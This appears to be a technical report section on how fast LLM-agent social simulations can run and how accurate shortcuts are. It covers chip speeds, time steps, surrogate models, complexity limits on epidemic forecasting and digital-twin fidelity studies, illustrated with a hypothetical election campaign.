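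running time ≈ *T* × *N* × *R* ÷ *P*

*T* is the average time for one call to the language model, *N* is the number of agents, *R* is the number of rounds, and *P* is the number of calls that run at once. With 5-second calls, 100 agents and 20 rounds, a simulation that makes one call at a time takes 10,000 seconds. If all 100 agents make their calls together, *P* equals *N* and the running time falls to *T* × *R*, or 100 seconds, which more machines can't reduce.

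Kuroki and colleagues tested this on a simulated stock market whose agents used OpenAI's GPT-5. One cycle of borrowing, trading, predicting and reporting took 7 minutes 53 seconds with 50 agents and 9 minutes 9 seconds with 500. By contrast, *AgentEconomist* (2026), a paper on a system for running economic experiments, reports that running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of households, and that a typical experiment with only five households takes about 20 minutes. The formula gives this proportional growth when *P* stays fixed as *N* grows.

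The formula assumes that nobody has to wait for anyone else within a round, so Alder's meeting takes at least three rounds: one for the question, one for the replies and one for the decision.

### Letting distant agents run ahead

The original Smallville program moved forward in steps of ten simulated seconds and called the language model for one agent at a time. Xie and colleagues instead let all 25 agents make their calls together and advanced the clock when the last one finished, but on average only 1.94 calls were running at any moment. In most steps, a few agents had a lot to do, such as holding a conversation, and the others waited for them.

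Most of this waiting is unnecessary, because people on opposite sides of town can't affect each other in the next ten seconds. AI Metropolis, the system Xie and colleagues built, lets some agents get ahead of others in simulated time. Agent A may start its next step if every agent B that is level with it or behind it is far enough away:

distance from A to B > range of sight + top speed × (steps A is ahead of B + 1)

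In Smallville, an agent can see four squares away, and in each step it can move one square or change something one square away. If two agents stay 30 squares apart, one can get 25 steps ahead of the other, or about four minutes of simulated time, before it has to wait. This limit prevents the agent from walking into a scene before the software has computed what happened there earlier. Agents at the same step and within five squares of each other have to advance together. When many calls are waiting, the software first serves the agents that are furthest behind, because they are the most likely to be holding others up.

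AI Metropolis ran simulations 1.3 to 4.15 times as fast as a version in which every agent waits for all the others at each step. Xie and colleagues also compared it with an ideal schedule, built afterwards from the complete log, in which agents waited only for those they met. No live simulation could use such a schedule, because nobody knows in advance who will meet. In a busy hour on eight chips, AI Metropolis reached 53% of the ideal speed with 25 agents and 97% with 1,000. However, the larger populations were copies of Smallville placed side by side, and residents of different copies never interacted, which made them easier to divide than a real city.

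Even so, the simulation ran slower than real time. One busy simulated hour with 500 agents took 6,148 seconds on eight Nvidia L4 chips, or 0.59 times real-time speed. An ideal schedule would have taken 5,683 seconds, so better scheduling could have saved only about eight minutes. The remaining delay came mostly from the chips, which were modest even in 2024, when Xie and colleagues published their results.

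The rule for running ahead works less well when news travels faster than people do, because the top speed in the formula covers information as well as walking. A phone call or a television broadcast crosses the whole map in a single step. Xie and colleagues suggest that software could measure distance through a social network instead, which would help if news passed slowly from friend to friend. In the last week of an election, however, a video can reach most voters within hours and any adviser can phone any editor, so few of the agents who matter would be far enough from the others to run ahead.

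### How fast a language model can answer in 2026

The speeds that chip makers advertise are often totals across many answers generated at the same time. Hart (2026), in *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*, reports 21,333 tokens per second from one AMD chip running the large model DeepSeek-R1. That figure helps estimate how many agents a chip can serve, but the critical path depends on how fast the chip generates a single answer, which can be far slower.

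The fastest published speed for a single answer is 17,000 tokens per second, from a chip by the Canadian company Taalas (Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*). Taalas built one language model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, directly into the chip's circuits. The model dates from July 2024, and Taalas compressed its parameters to 3 or 6 bits each. *Taalas HC1*, by kaitchup, reports about 12,000 tokens per second for the much larger DeepSeek-R1, but that figure comes from a simulation of a system with several chips.

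Other companies have made larger models answer quickly by keeping the parameters in memory on the chip itself, which avoids fetching them from separate memory chips for every token. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX system ran Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, at 3,431 tokens per second in an independent test by Artificial Analysis and at 10,996 in Nvidia's own demonstration. The system handled one request at a time in the independent test, which gives the highest speed per answer but leaves much of an expensive machine idle. According to Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, a Czech report, Amazon's new Trainium3SR system runs its coding model Ergo at up to 2,200 tokens per second.

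These speeds set an upper limit on the speedup of a run:

maximum speedup = simulated length of a step ÷ real time for the longest chain of calls in that step

The table applies this to ten-second steps, assuming an agent has to make one call in every step. A short reply is 22 tokens, the average in Smallville. The last column is for agents that write 1,000 tokens of reasoning before they reply, as many of today's models do.

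| System and model | Tokens per second, one answer | Maximum speedup, short reply | Maximum speedup, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas, Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 | 7,800 | 170 |
| Groq 3 LPX, Gemma 4 31B (Nvidia's demonstration) | 10,996 | 5,000 | 110 |
| Groq 3 LPX, Gemma 4 31B (independent test) | 3,431 | 1,600 | 34 |
| Trainium3SR, Ergo | 2,200 | 1,000 | 22 |
| Next-fastest public service, Gemma 4 31B | 870 | 400 | 9 |
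| Trainium3 alone, Ergo | 400 | 180 | 4 |

Alder's campaign needs a speedup of 42 to get its forecast in 12 hours. Every system in the table is fast enough if the agents give short replies. If they reason first, only Taalas's chip and the Groq system at the speed of Nvidia's demonstration are fast enough. Ergo would take half an hour without the reasoning and about 23 hours with it. A modeller may therefore have to choose between letting the agents reason and getting the forecast on time.

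Real runs would be slower than these limits, which leave out the time to read the prompt, search the agent's memory and pass data between machines. A step with three calls in a row, like Alder's meeting, divides the speedup by three. Chip designers are working to reduce these delays. OpenAI says its first chip, Jalapeno, returns complete answers 1.7 to 3.6 times faster than the commercial systems it was compared with (Mathur, *'We made a chip and it is fast'*). Mathur notes that even small delays add up when an agent makes several requests in a row.

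Skipping periods when nothing happens removes part of the limit. *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test that replays several weeks of real events to an AI agent, advances its clock only when the agent chooses to wait. This works well for one agent that acts a few times a week. With a million agents, at least one is nearly always doing something, so the software can skip time only for agents that no other agent is about to affect.

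*ReLiveGym* also treats the agent's thinking as taking no simulated time, on the grounds that the agent rarely acts. In a simulated television debate, this assumption would change the result, because a candidate who needs twenty seconds to find an answer would seem to reply at once.

### Ten-second steps and the speed of light

Simulating 30 years in 30 seconds takes a speedup of 32 million, about 4,000 times the highest limit in the table. The number of steps shows why:

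30 years ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 9.5×10^7 steps

30 seconds ÷ 9.5×10^7 steps ≈ 3.2×10^(−7) seconds, or about 0.3 microseconds per step

Light travels about 95 metres in that time. If one agent's action can affect another in the next step, the machines computing them can't be farther apart than that, which is less than the length of a large data centre. If the machines have to exchange a question and an answer within one step, the limit falls to about 47 metres.

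Today's hardware limits the simulation's speed long before the speed of light does. Taalas's chip takes 59 microseconds to write a single token, during which the simulation should have completed about 185 steps. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX system takes 0.35 microseconds just to send a signal from one chip to another, slightly longer than a whole step. Tom's Hardware estimates that a model with 31 billion parameters has to be spread over about 62 of these chips.

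The distances are smaller still for brain-like agents. Bostrom estimates that each connection between nerve cells passes on 100 signals a second, or one every ten milliseconds. At a speedup of 32 million, the gap between signals shrinks to 0.3 nanoseconds, in which light travels about 9.5 centimetres. Parts of the simulated brain that respond to each other from one signal to the next would have to fit within that distance. The sugar-cube-sized computer that Drexler imagined would be small enough, so physics doesn't rule out such an agent, but it does rule out spreading the agent's brain over racks of chips, as companies now do with large language models.

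If the forecaster is willing to wait longer than 30 seconds, Taalas's chip could get through 30 years of ten-second steps in about 34 hours at the table's limits for short replies, and Trainium3SR with Ergo could do so in about 11 days. Both would finish long before the events they were meant to predict, if somebody could pay for enough chips to serve the whole population at that speed.

### Weekly steps

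The other way to go faster is to use longer steps. Thirty years contain 1,565 weeks, so a simulation that covers them in thirty seconds, one week at a time, has about 19 milliseconds for each step. In that time, Taalas's chip can generate about 325 tokens, and Ergo about 42. Light travels some 5,700 kilometres in 19 milliseconds, so the machines could be on different continents. The critical path therefore allows thirty years to be simulated in thirty seconds if each agent makes one short decision a week.

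If each step of the simulation covers a week, agents can't respond to one another within that week. Each decides what to do based on what the others did the week before. A rumour that needs ten retellings to reach a newspaper takes ten weeks, when in reality it might take an afternoon. Real depositors can empty a bank in a few days, but simulated ones would all decide at once whether to withdraw, without seeing any queue outside.

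With weekly steps, Alder's 21-day campaign would consist of three steps. Suppose Alder stumbles in a debate on Tuesday, Birch releases an advertisement about it on Wednesday, two newspapers withdraw their support on Friday and a donor leaves on Saturday. Either the donor leaves three weeks after the debate, when the election is already over, or one call to the language model has to generate the whole week's events. In the second case, the result comes from the model's estimate of how the events affected one another rather than from the agents' interactions.

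A modeller can put several rounds of discussion into each simulated week, but the rounds must run in order, which lengthens the critical path. Twenty rounds a week would leave less than a millisecond for each, and even Taalas's chip takes 1.3 milliseconds to produce a short reply. A surrogate that uses less compute could answer faster, if it imitated the agent accurately enough.

Long time steps do less harm when the events being simulated are slow. Farmer's housing model moved forward a month at a time and the Austrian model a quarter at a time, which suits decisions such as buying a house or hiring staff. Long steps cause problems when a slow process depends on a fast one. An economy may change slowly for years and then reverse direction within a week because a bank fails, and a model with quarterly steps can include that failure only as a change between one quarter and the next.

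### How fast simulated societies have run

The speedups of actual simulations also depend mostly on how much happens in a simulated day. Several of the figures below come from *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), which compares its own simulation with earlier ones.

| Simulation | Agents | Simulated time | Real time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | 25 | 2 days | several days | at most 1 |
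| AI Metropolis, busy hour | 500 | 1 hour | 1 hour 42 minutes | 0.59 |
| Project Sid | large populations | 12 game days | 4 hours | 72 |
| Agentopia | 100 | 10 years | – | – |
| Agentopia on a home computer | 5 | 1 year | 33–40 hours | about 220–265 |
| Emergence World | 10 in each world | 15 days | 15 days | 1 |

Project Sid, by the company Altera AI, put its agents into the building game Minecraft, where they took up specialised jobs and spread a religion. Its speedup of 72 comes from the game's clock, which fits a day into 20 real minutes. An agent that takes five seconds to answer a question uses six minutes of game time. Twelve game days pass in four hours, but the agents got no more talking done in that time than people would, so the speedup for conversation was about one.

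*Agentopia* (2026) covers far more simulated time, following 100 agents for ten years as they pursue careers, make friends and try to meet their needs. It tests whether a language model can learn social skills from such a life. A complete run takes 567,000 calls to the model and 13.7 billion tokens, according to a summary by the teaching site DAIR.AI. That is only ten times as many calls as Smallville uses in a single simulated day. Each agent gets about 5,700 calls for the whole decade, as many as a Smallville agent uses in two and a half days.

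Agentopia runs ahead of real time by dividing life into weeks. Each week, the agents plan, arrange to meet, carry out their activities and review how things went. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (Luo, 2026) describes the original design as having one slot a day for solo activities, with the same activity allowed to recur on several days of the week. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) reports that Agentopia's creators acknowledge that taking turns differs from perceiving events in real time. A decade simulated this way could show how friendships and careers tend to develop, but it would leave out most of what happens in an election week.

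Luo ran a small version with five agents, using an 8-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card. Although the software made only one model call at a time, a simulated year took less than two days. Two runs completed the year, but a third stopped after 50 weeks because the agents' history had grown too long for the model's prompt. This problem gets worse the longer a simulation lasts.

Luo also divided each day into four six-hour blocks instead of one slot. In a ten-week comparison, this produced 2.7 times as many activity records per agent. Among descriptions of what agents did alone, 57.6% were exact repeats of earlier ones with one slot a day, but only 10.1% were with four blocks. Each version was run only once, and more of the four-block records had missing answers, but the comparison suggests that much of the original version's speed came from simulating the same day repeatedly.

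Emergence World ran in real time. Akkil and colleagues built a town with more than 40 locations and set its clock to New York time. The agents could read the real weather and news, use more than 120 software tools, and pass laws if 70% of those voting agreed. Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town for 15 days with the same roles and rules. Four copies each used a different language model, and the fifth used a mixture. *Five Identical Worlds, One Swapped Model* (2026) reports that all ten agents in one town survived and added 32 articles to their constitution, while those in another killed one another off within four days.

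Running the five towns in parallel produced up to 75 days of simulated history in 15 real days, but no town reached its fifteenth day any sooner. Faster chips wouldn't have helped either, because the agents were reading live news. Akkil and colleagues say the live feeds can be switched off to make experiments repeatable. A forecaster would have to switch them off to get ahead of the real world.

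## Whether cheaper agents and mathematical shortcuts keep the answer right

Calling a language model less often makes a simulation cheaper and faster, so researchers who simulate millions of people replace most of the calls. A small network can imitate the model's answers, one answer can serve a whole group of similar people, or an equation can track the population while the agents supply the details. All three methods discard information about individuals. Computer scientists have also proved theorems about which forecasts can have a shortcut, and these theorems limit simulation less than the papers' titles suggest.

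### One billion agents in Light Society

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes Light Society, a system that simulates a billion agents. Earlier simulations with language-model agents had reached about ten million. The agents in Light Society argue about a single statement, such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment", and each one agrees, disagrees or is neutral. They share 10,000 profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's backgrounds and beliefs, so about 100,000 agents have the same profile.

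The 200 million agents with the most connections are influencers, and the other 800 million are their audience. In each of 100 rounds, the software picks 1% of the influencers at random, and each of them tries to persuade every audience member in its network. Only audience members can change their opinions, so the influencers keep the ones they start with.

Calling a language model for every attempt at persuasion would cost far too much. Guan and colleagues instead had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash decide about 400,000 sample encounters for each topic. They trained a small neural network, the surrogate, to imitate those decisions, and used it to fill in a table of every possible encounter:

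10,000 influencer profiles × 10,000 audience profiles × 3 opinions × 3 opinions = 900 million entries

During the billion-agent run, the software looks up each encounter in the table and changes the listener's opinion accordingly, without running a model. The simulation therefore needs little computation, but this also limits the agents. They don't remember earlier arguments and can't make up new ones, and two listeners with the same profile and opinion always react identically to the same kind of influencer.

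Alder's campaign could use such a table to follow opinion on one statement, but not to predict the effect of an embarrassing video. *APS* (2026) rebuilt this kind of surrogate to compare it with another method. It warns that a new topic, population, prompt or language model generally requires new answers from the language model and more training.

To check the surrogate, Guan and colleagues ran a network of 10,000 agents five times, with the surrogate making 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the decisions. The language model made every decision in the 0% run, which makes that run a baseline for the others. In all five runs, the share of agents who agreed fell at first and then recovered, with turning points at nearly the same times. Guan and colleagues describe the curves as "qualitatively consistent". But the test network was 100,000 times smaller than the full one, and the test didn't compare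 the surrogate with people.

A second check compared single decisions. On the unemployment statement, five types of surrogate scored between 0.75 and 0.77 for individual answers, where 1 is perfect. They differed much more in how often listeners changed their minds. The type used for the billion-agent run was 8.6 percentage points away from the language model's rate, and the worst was 19.4 points away.

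The two measures can disagree because some mistakes cancel out. Suppose one surrogate wrongly converts 10 listeners out of 100 and wrongly leaves 10 others unmoved. It makes 20 mistakes but gets the total number of conversions right. Another surrogate wrongly converts 8 listeners and makes no other mistakes, so its total is 8 too high. Over many rounds, the second surrogate would probably distort a forecast of public opinion more. Guan and colleagues therefore chose their final version partly by how well it matched the overall rate of change.

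### Small differences between runs

Guan and colleagues also repeated the billion-agent simulation five times, with different random choices of influencers. The standard deviation between runs never exceeded 0.006% of the average share holding an opinion. If 40% of the audience agreed, a typical run would differ from the average by at most about 0.002 percentage points.

Most of this precision comes from the number of agents. If 800 million people each picked one of the three opinions at random, the spread in the share picking "agree", relative to its size, would be:

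√(1/3 × 2/3 ÷ 800,000,000) ÷ (1/3) ≈ 0.005%

Random picking would produce about the same spread as in Light Society, even though it would be a terrible model of public opinion. The small spread therefore shows that chance hardly affects the simulator's answer, but not that the answer is accurate.

The answer changes much more when the modeller chooses a different language or network. For a statement about short videos and attention spans, listeners changed their minds in 30.1% of encounters when Gemini worked in Chinese and 25.3% when it worked in French, and the difference also appeared in the results for the whole population. In another experiment, Guan and colleagues put the same 1,000 agents on six networks. After 20 simulated days, between 33% and 39% of the agents were sceptical on the three sparse networks, compared with between 49% and 64% on the three dense ones, which included part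 of a real friendship network from the streaming site Twitch.

A forecaster who chose a sparse network and ran it a thousand times would get nearly the same answer each time and see no sign of the problem. Guan and colleagues say the results are best read as hypotheses to test, not as evidence about real societies.

### One answer for many people

A modeller can also keep the language model but query it less often. In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024) simulated all 8.4 million residents of New York City this way during the COVID-19 pandemic. They gave the model a person's age, sex, income and location, along with recent case numbers and government payments, and asked whether the person would stay at home or go to work. Everyone with the same description gets the same prompt, so the model needs to answer it only a few times for each such group,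 which they call an archetype.

If the model answers "yes" to staying at home in two out of three tries for an archetype with 50,000 members, the simulation gives each member a two-thirds chance of staying at home and draws each decision separately. About 400 calls to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 covered one weekly decision for the entire city.

Chopra and colleagues compared three kinds of agents by fitting each model to past data and then forecasting later infections and unemployment. The table gives the mean squared errors, so lower is better.

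| Agents | Unemployment | Infections |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 million, using archetypes | 24.6 | 95 |
| 8.4 million, following hand-written rules | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| 300 individual language-model agents, scaled up to the city | 57.0 | 4,312 |

The archetypes won easily, but they were compared with only 300 individual language-model agents, because each model was limited to 300 calls per step. Nobody ran 8.4 million individual language-model agents, so the test can't show how much accuracy is lost when agents share answers. Chopra and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-3.5's training data may have included information that people at the time didn't have. In a separate check, simulated changes in people's willingness to work were positively correlated with official figures in only three of the city's five boroughs.

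Archetypes leave out some of the ways real groups surprise forecasters. Because the 50,000 decisions are drawn independently, the share staying at home will nearly always be within half a percentage point of two-thirds. Real neighbours copy one another, so a whole district may stay at home together. *GenWorld* (2026), which trained smaller models to run a city of more than 200,000 agents, notes that archetypes can reduce both variety among individuals and their ability to adapt during a run.

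A candidate such as Alder, whose decisions matter individually, would still need separate calls to the model.

Groups can also change as the simulation runs. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation*, group agents by their position in the network, their current opinion, their resistance to changing it and what they have just heard. One language model call then covers the whole group for that step. This reduced token use by 40% to 90% in tests with up to 10,000 agents. The reduction is much smaller than with archetypes, but an agent who hears something different can leave the group.

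### Public mood and individual doubts

Another shortcut lets agents respond to a summary of the population instead of to one another. In an earlier system called MF-LLM, one language model writes a short description of the public mood, a second writes people's reactions to it, and the first then updates the description. Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation*, show why such a simulation can get stuck. Once outside news stops arriving:

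expected growth of the majority per step ≥ agents' lean towards the majority − error in the summary

If 60% of posts support Alder, and the agents lean a further 2 points towards the majority, and the summary is off by at most half a point, then Alder's expected share at the next step is at least 61.5%, so the majority tends to keep growing. In reality, many of Alder's supporters might be close to switching, but the summary doesn't include that.

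Zhang and colleagues' own system, M²Sim, combines a population-level equation with individual states. A trained network calculates the share of people holding each opinion state from the previous shares, a written summary, the latest news and the people taking part. It also gives each participant an opinion state. The agents act on their own state and the population shares, and their actions update the summary.

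Zhang and colleagues tested both systems on real online discussions, mostly from the Chinese site Weibo. They used KL divergence to measure how far the simulated mix of actions was from the real mix. A score of 0 is a perfect match.

| Test | MF-LLM | M²Sim |
|---|---|---|
| Short run | 0.049 | 0.045 |
| Whole discussion | 1.249 | 0.309 |
| Whole discussion in which opinion reversed | 1.643 | 0.543 |

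Leaving out the individual states made almost no difference on short runs but roughly quadrupled the error over whole discussions. A campaign that tested a shortcut on three days of data could easily miss a fault that would ruin a three-week forecast. Even M²Sim's error was about seven times larger over whole discussions than on short runs, and both systems received real posts during a warm-up period.

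### Systems that have to run step by step

An astronomer can calculate where an idealised planet will be in a thousand years without working through the years in between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* that many systems allow no such shortcut. He calls them computationally irreducible, meaning that predicting such a system takes almost as many steps as the system itself goes through. Cannell made a similar claim about predicting minds.

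If human societies are irreducible, no surrogate or equation can reproduce everything that happens in them, and only a full simulation could give a complete answer. Such a simulation could still make forecasts, because a fast computer could get through the same steps sooner than the real society does.

Forecasters rarely want a complete answer, though. The review *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10^25 air molecules. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but nobody needs those paths to forecast the room's temperature. Israeli and Goldenfeld made this point in reply to Wolfram in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, using his favourite examples, cellular automata.

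Israeli and Goldenfeld studied automata made of rows of black and white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Rule 146, one of 256 possible rules, produces a seemingly random pattern. They divided its cells into groups of three and called a group black only if all three cells were black. The groups then follow a very simple rule, in which a group is black only if it and both neighbouring groups were black three steps earlier.

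A row of 101 black groups therefore loses one group at each end every three steps, and the last one disappears after 51 × 3 = 153 steps. Anyone can calculate this without running the automaton, but the calculation doesn't give the colour of any particular cell. Finding that colour might still require running every step.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarser descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, but a coarser description isn't always easier to predict. Rule 110 was the only rule they knew to be proven irreducible, and the predictable description they found for it is the trivial fact that a certain pattern of five cells can never appear after the start. They could also construct an irreducible system with a useful simple description, by giving each cell a second, independent state that follows an easy rule. So irreducibility doesn't rule out coarse forecasts, but a society isn't guaranteed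 to have a coarse description worth forecasting.

A description works if summarising and running forward can happen in either order:

summary of (detailed system run forward) = simple system run forward from (summary)

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) uses the gap between the two sides to define the error of a surrogate for language-model agents. Its method collects a few hundred to a few thousand decisions from the language model, fits a formula with a few adjustable numbers to them, and uses that formula to simulate a large society on a laptop.

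Suppose two districts both give Alder 52%, but many of Alder's supporters in one of them are about to switch. A formula that starts from the vote shares alone would give both districts the same forecast, so it can't be right about both. M²Sim's individual states are meant to supply the information that the vote shares leave out.

### Epidemics two steps ahead

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. #P contains the problems of counting such solutions. A problem is NP-hard or #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the corresponding class. Most computer scientists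 believe no such method exists.

Rosenkrantz, Vullikanti and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limitations on efficiently forecasting certain epidemic measures in network models*, applied these ideas to a disease that spreads through a known network. An infected person has one time step to infect each contact, with a known probability, then recovers and can't be infected again. Someone with two infected contacts, who have a 3/4 and a 1/2 chance of passing on the disease, avoids infection with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

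The forecaster knows the network, every probability and who is infected at the start, and must calculate the exact probability that at least a given number of people in some group catch the disease at a given step. This is easy for the first step but #P-hard for every later one. Calculating the exact probability that new infections peak at a given step is #P-hard even for the first step. An earlier paper, *Finding the probability of infection in an SIR network is NP-Hard*, has a related result about the chance that one particular person becomes infected.

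The second step is harder because the first has many possible outcomes. If each of 60 people could catch the disease at the start, there are 2^60, or about 10^18, combinations to consider. The chances of infection are also no longer independent for people who share a contact.

These theorems are about the worst case. They imply that no fast method works on every network, if the usual beliefs about P and #P are right, but real networks may be easier. Rosenkrantz and colleagues stress that their results don't rule out methods that work well in practice. The results still hold for some realistic kinds of network, such as those in which a few people have very many contacts, and they also apply to the spread of opinions.

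A forecaster can usually avoid the exact calculation by sampling. If the disease infects at least 500 people in 3,000 of 10,000 simulated epidemics, the estimated probability is 30%, with a typical sampling error of:

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

The number of runs needed for this precision doesn't depend on the size of the population, although each run takes longer in a larger one. Sampling works much less well for rare events. If an event's true probability is one in a billion, it will almost certainly not occur in any of 10,000 runs. Rosenkrantz and colleagues also prove that some approximations are hard, but their result involves probabilities that can be extremely small.

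Averages are also easier to compute. The expected number of new infections can be calculated quickly and exactly for the first two steps. For any fixed number of steps, random sampling can also give a provably good approximation of the chance that everyone in a small group has been infected by the end. The University of Virginia Biocomplexity Institute's *Simulation-based Forecasts Best, Study Finds* presents the theorems as a reason to prefer simulation to purely analytic methods. The theorems give reason to doubt that a formula could replace simulation everywhere, but they don't show on their own that simulation is accurate.

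The overall course of an epidemic in a large population can be fairly easy to predict. *Epidemic Forecasting on Networks* proves that a few samples of the network are enough to estimate the course and size of an outbreak under certain conditions. *Algorithms Using Local Graph Features to Predict Epidemics* (2021) requires that people's neighbourhoods follow a stable statistical pattern as the network grows, and that no large part of the network is nearly cut off from the rest. *Why is it easier to predict the epidemic curve than to reconstruct* (Keliger and Horváth, 2026) proves for a related model that a forecast of the total can be accurate even when it relies on a badly wrong picture of who meets whom. By analogy, the number of voters who hear a rumour about Alder may be much easier to forecast than whether the rumour reaches a particular donor by Friday.

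### Whether something will ever happen

The hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes, are called PSPACE-complete. One of them is deciding whether a network of simple on-off agents, all updating together by fixed rules, will ever get from one given state to another. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Synchronous Dynamical Systems* (Eiben, Ganian and colleagues, 2023) proves that the problem stays this hard even if the network is nearly tree-shaped and each agent responds to at most three others. It becomes manageable if the network has no long paths.

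The difficulty comes from asking whether something will ever happen, because a simulation can run for a very long time before it starts repeating. Eiben and colleagues built a chain in which each agent responds only to itself and the one before it. With 100 agents, the chain takes 2^51 steps, or about two million billion, to start repeating. At a billion steps a second, that would take 26 days, and every two agents added would double the time.

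The question can be even harder for systems whose states are arbitrary fractions, because no program can answer it correctly for all of them. In *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, Blanc (2026) studies systems in which sufficiently small disturbances don't change which states are reachable. With suitable limits on the size of the disturbances and the complexity of the rules, a program can answer the question for these systems, but the problem is still PSPACE-complete.

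An election forecast has a deadline, which makes the problem much easier. Alder's 21-day campaign contains 181,440 ten-second steps, so a computer can run them all and look at the result. Blanc notes that if each step is quick to compute and the number of steps is limited in advance, the problem is only PTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P. Computer scientists generally believe that parallel machines can't greatly speed up every such problem, so even with a deadline, a computer may have to run the steps in order.

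## How closely simulated people match real ones

Simulating events step by step is useful only if the agents act as people would at each step, and a more capable language model doesn't guarantee that. If many of Alder's supporters are wrong about Alder's tax policy, a model with accurate information about the policy will simulate them badly unless it can reproduce their mistakes. Researchers therefore have to measure the agents' similarity to people separately from the model's capability, usually by asking real people and their simulated counterparts the same questions.

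### Interviews with 1,052 Americans

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and views for about two hours each. To simulate each person, the researchers put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, in a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o and told it to imitate that person. The people and their agents then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

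People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later. Park and colleagues divided the agents' accuracy by the participants' own consistency:

normalised accuracy = 68.85% of answers matched by the agent ÷ 81.25% repeated by the person ≈ 0.85

Nearly a third of the agents' answers were wrong, despite the score of 85%. An agent that knows nothing about its person would still score far above zero. In a revision from late 2026, Park and colleagues calculated that giving everyone the most common answer to each question would match 57.2% of answers to 132 of the questions. The participants repeated 78.8% of their own answers to those questions, so this method's normalised accuracy would be about 0.73. In the original study, agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71 on all 177 questions.

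In their interviews, people stated the answer to about one question in ten and said enough to infer it for about four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. A forecaster could legitimately use such clues too, but an interview contains fewer clues to how someone will react to a scandal that hasn't happened yet.

Interviews also helped much less with behaviour than with opinions. In five economic games played for real money, including one where a player decides how much to share with another, agents built from interviews matched people's choices no better than agents built from demographic facts.

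### Digital twins on new questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test of digital twins, which are language-model agents built to imitate particular people. Each twin received its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The researchers then ran 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation, which gave them 164 outcomes on which to compare the twins with the real people.

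Accuracy here is one minus the average gap between a twin's answer and the person's, measured as a share of the scale. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
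| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The 500 answers improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, which is one point off for each person. Twins built from all 500 answers might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off for each.

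Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, partly because they calculated them differently. They compared each person's answers with the agent's across many questions. An agent can do well on that measure by agreeing with statements that nearly everybody agrees with. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and compared many people's answers with their twins', which shows whether the twins differ from one another as the people do. Alder's campaign would need twins that capture these differences to work out which voters a leaflet might persuade.

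The twins also tended to get factual questions right when the people they simulated didn't, and they reproduced famous findings more readily than new ones. For example, people tend to stick with an option already selected for them. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had been trained on text about the classic version.

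### Stronger models and closer likeness

Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the older GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off gave the best overall results, and even its correlation was only 0.23. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports something similar for people's habits with passwords and personal data. GPT-4.1-Nano simulated users better than the larger GPT-4.1, and extra reasoning didn't help GPT-5. One suggested reason is that most people treat security as a distraction from what they want to do, while stronger models give idealised answers.

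In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 85 models trained with different amounts of computing power. The models predicted answers to the World Values Survey, choices in psychology experiments, and the 2019 answers of individual Americans in a study that began in 1986. Errors fell steadily on all three tasks as training computing power increased.

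The researchers then used 35 larger models to estimate what this means for accuracy. They expect most simulations of opinions and behaviour to improve quickly, but expect slower progress on opinions that are rare in English web text and on how individuals change over the years, which a forecaster needs to simulate. Larger models were no better at reproducing some human biases, even after fine-tuning (further training on the task itself). One of these biases is risk aversion, which leads many people to prefer a sure $45 to an even chance of $100. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the results for today's best models are an extrapolation.

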